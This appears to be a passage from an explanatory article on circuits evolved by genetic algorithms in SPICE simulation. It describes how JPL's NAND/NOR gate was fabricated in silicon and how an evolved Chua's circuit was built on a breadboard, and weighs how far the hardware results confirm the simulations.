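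An evolved AND gate could drive a fixed capacitor but not a copy of itself. Its inputs were connected to the sources and drains of transistors, so they drew current from whatever drove them, and the output voltage degraded when one AND gate drove another. Trefzer found essentially the same fault in his mixed inputs. The JPL group fixed the problem by allowing inputs to connect only to transistor gates, which also made the search for logic gates that can drive one another almost ten times faster.

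Temperature can change a circuit's function. *Polymorphic Electronics*, by Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen, describes a gate that works as AND at 27 °C and as OR at 125 °C. They designed the test to produce this behavior. But 27 °C is also SPICE's default temperature, so a search for an ordinary AND gate at that setting could give the same circuit a perfect score.

### A gate in silicon

The JPL group used these lessons to evolve a gate for fabrication. The gate switches between NAND and NOR when the supply voltage changes between 3.3 and 1.8 volts. No conventional design existed for this requirement. The evolved gate has six transistors, compared with 14 for the equivalent built from standard gates.

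During the search, SPICE simulated 1.5 seconds of operation with every input transition that should change the output. Inputs could connect only to transistor gates. A typical run had 40 circuits per generation and 400 generations, or about 16,000 evaluations. The group then checked the winning circuit with a more detailed transistor model, a copy of the circuit as its load, supply voltages 10% above and below the nominal values, and temperatures of −20 and 200 °C. The circuit passed these checks and also worked in a model of another manufacturer's process.

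The group had the gate made in a 0.5-micrometer process. The chip gave the correct outputs for every input sequence tested, and the measurements agreed "very well" with the simulations. In *Silicon validation of evolution-designed circuits*, Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues (2003) call their work the first silicon implementation of circuits evolved in simulation. Five years later, Žaloudek and Sekanina reported only this one of the group's multifunction gates as fabricated.

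The result shows that a topology found by an unconstrained search can still work when built in silicon if the tests are broad enough. However, the circuit is small and digital, and digital outputs tolerate errors of several tenths of a volt, which would be unacceptable in a precise amplifier. The group's account also omits the supply current, so it does not show whether the gate wastes power.

### A chaotic circuit on a breadboard

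The best-documented analog example is a version of Chua's circuit, a simple oscillator whose voltages vary chaotically and never settle into a repeating pattern. It consists of two capacitors, a coil, a resistor and an unusual component called Chua's diode. Rák, Gandhi and Cserey (2009), in *Chua's Circuit Topology Evolution Using Genetic Algorithm*, evolved the diode. Its current i should depend on its voltage v as

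i = G_b·v + ½(G_a − G_b)·(|v + B| − |v − B|)

which describes three straight segments, with slope G_a between −B and +B and slope G_b outside.

The search connected resistors around op-amps or transistors, starting from a rough version of the desired circuit. SPICE computed each candidate's current at 1,000 to 2,000 voltages, and the score penalized errors in the current and in the slope of the current-voltage curve. Of 22 runs, 14 succeeded, typically within two hours on an ordinary computer.

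Several choices made the evolved circuits easier to build. The simulations used models of real commercial parts. When mutation reduced a resistor below 1 ohm, the program replaced it with a wire, and new resistors could not exceed 200 kilohms. Resistances had six decimal places during the search, but Rák and colleagues found that dropping the decimals made almost no difference.

A static curve leaves out speed, but this matters less here than it did for the cube-root circuit. With the published coil and capacitors, the circuit's natural frequency is at most about 12 kHz, which is slow for the op-amps.

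Rák and colleagues built one of the evolved circuits on a breadboard with a TL074CN, a common op-amp chip. The oscilloscope showed the three-segment curve and the double spiral typical of Chua's circuit. The table compares the evidence for this circuit and the JPL gate.

| Circuit | In SPICE | In hardware |
|---|---|---|
| NAND/NOR gate | Correct outputs at both supply voltages | Correct outputs; waveforms agree, no numerical errors given |
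| Chua's circuit | Three-segment curve and double spiral, shown for an OP400 op-amp version and a transistor version | Three-segment curve and double spiral, shown for the TL074CN version |

There are few records of SPICE-evolved circuits being built and measured. These two show that the circuits work, but they don't quantify SPICE's accuracy. The JPL group shows its gate's simulated and measured waveforms side by side without calculating the differences, and the published curves for Chua's circuit come from different versions.

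The breadboard result also comes from a favorable kind of circuit. The op-amps were finished commercial products with known behavior, and the search added only resistors of ordinary size. An evolved amplifier made of 25 individual transistors would be a much harder test.
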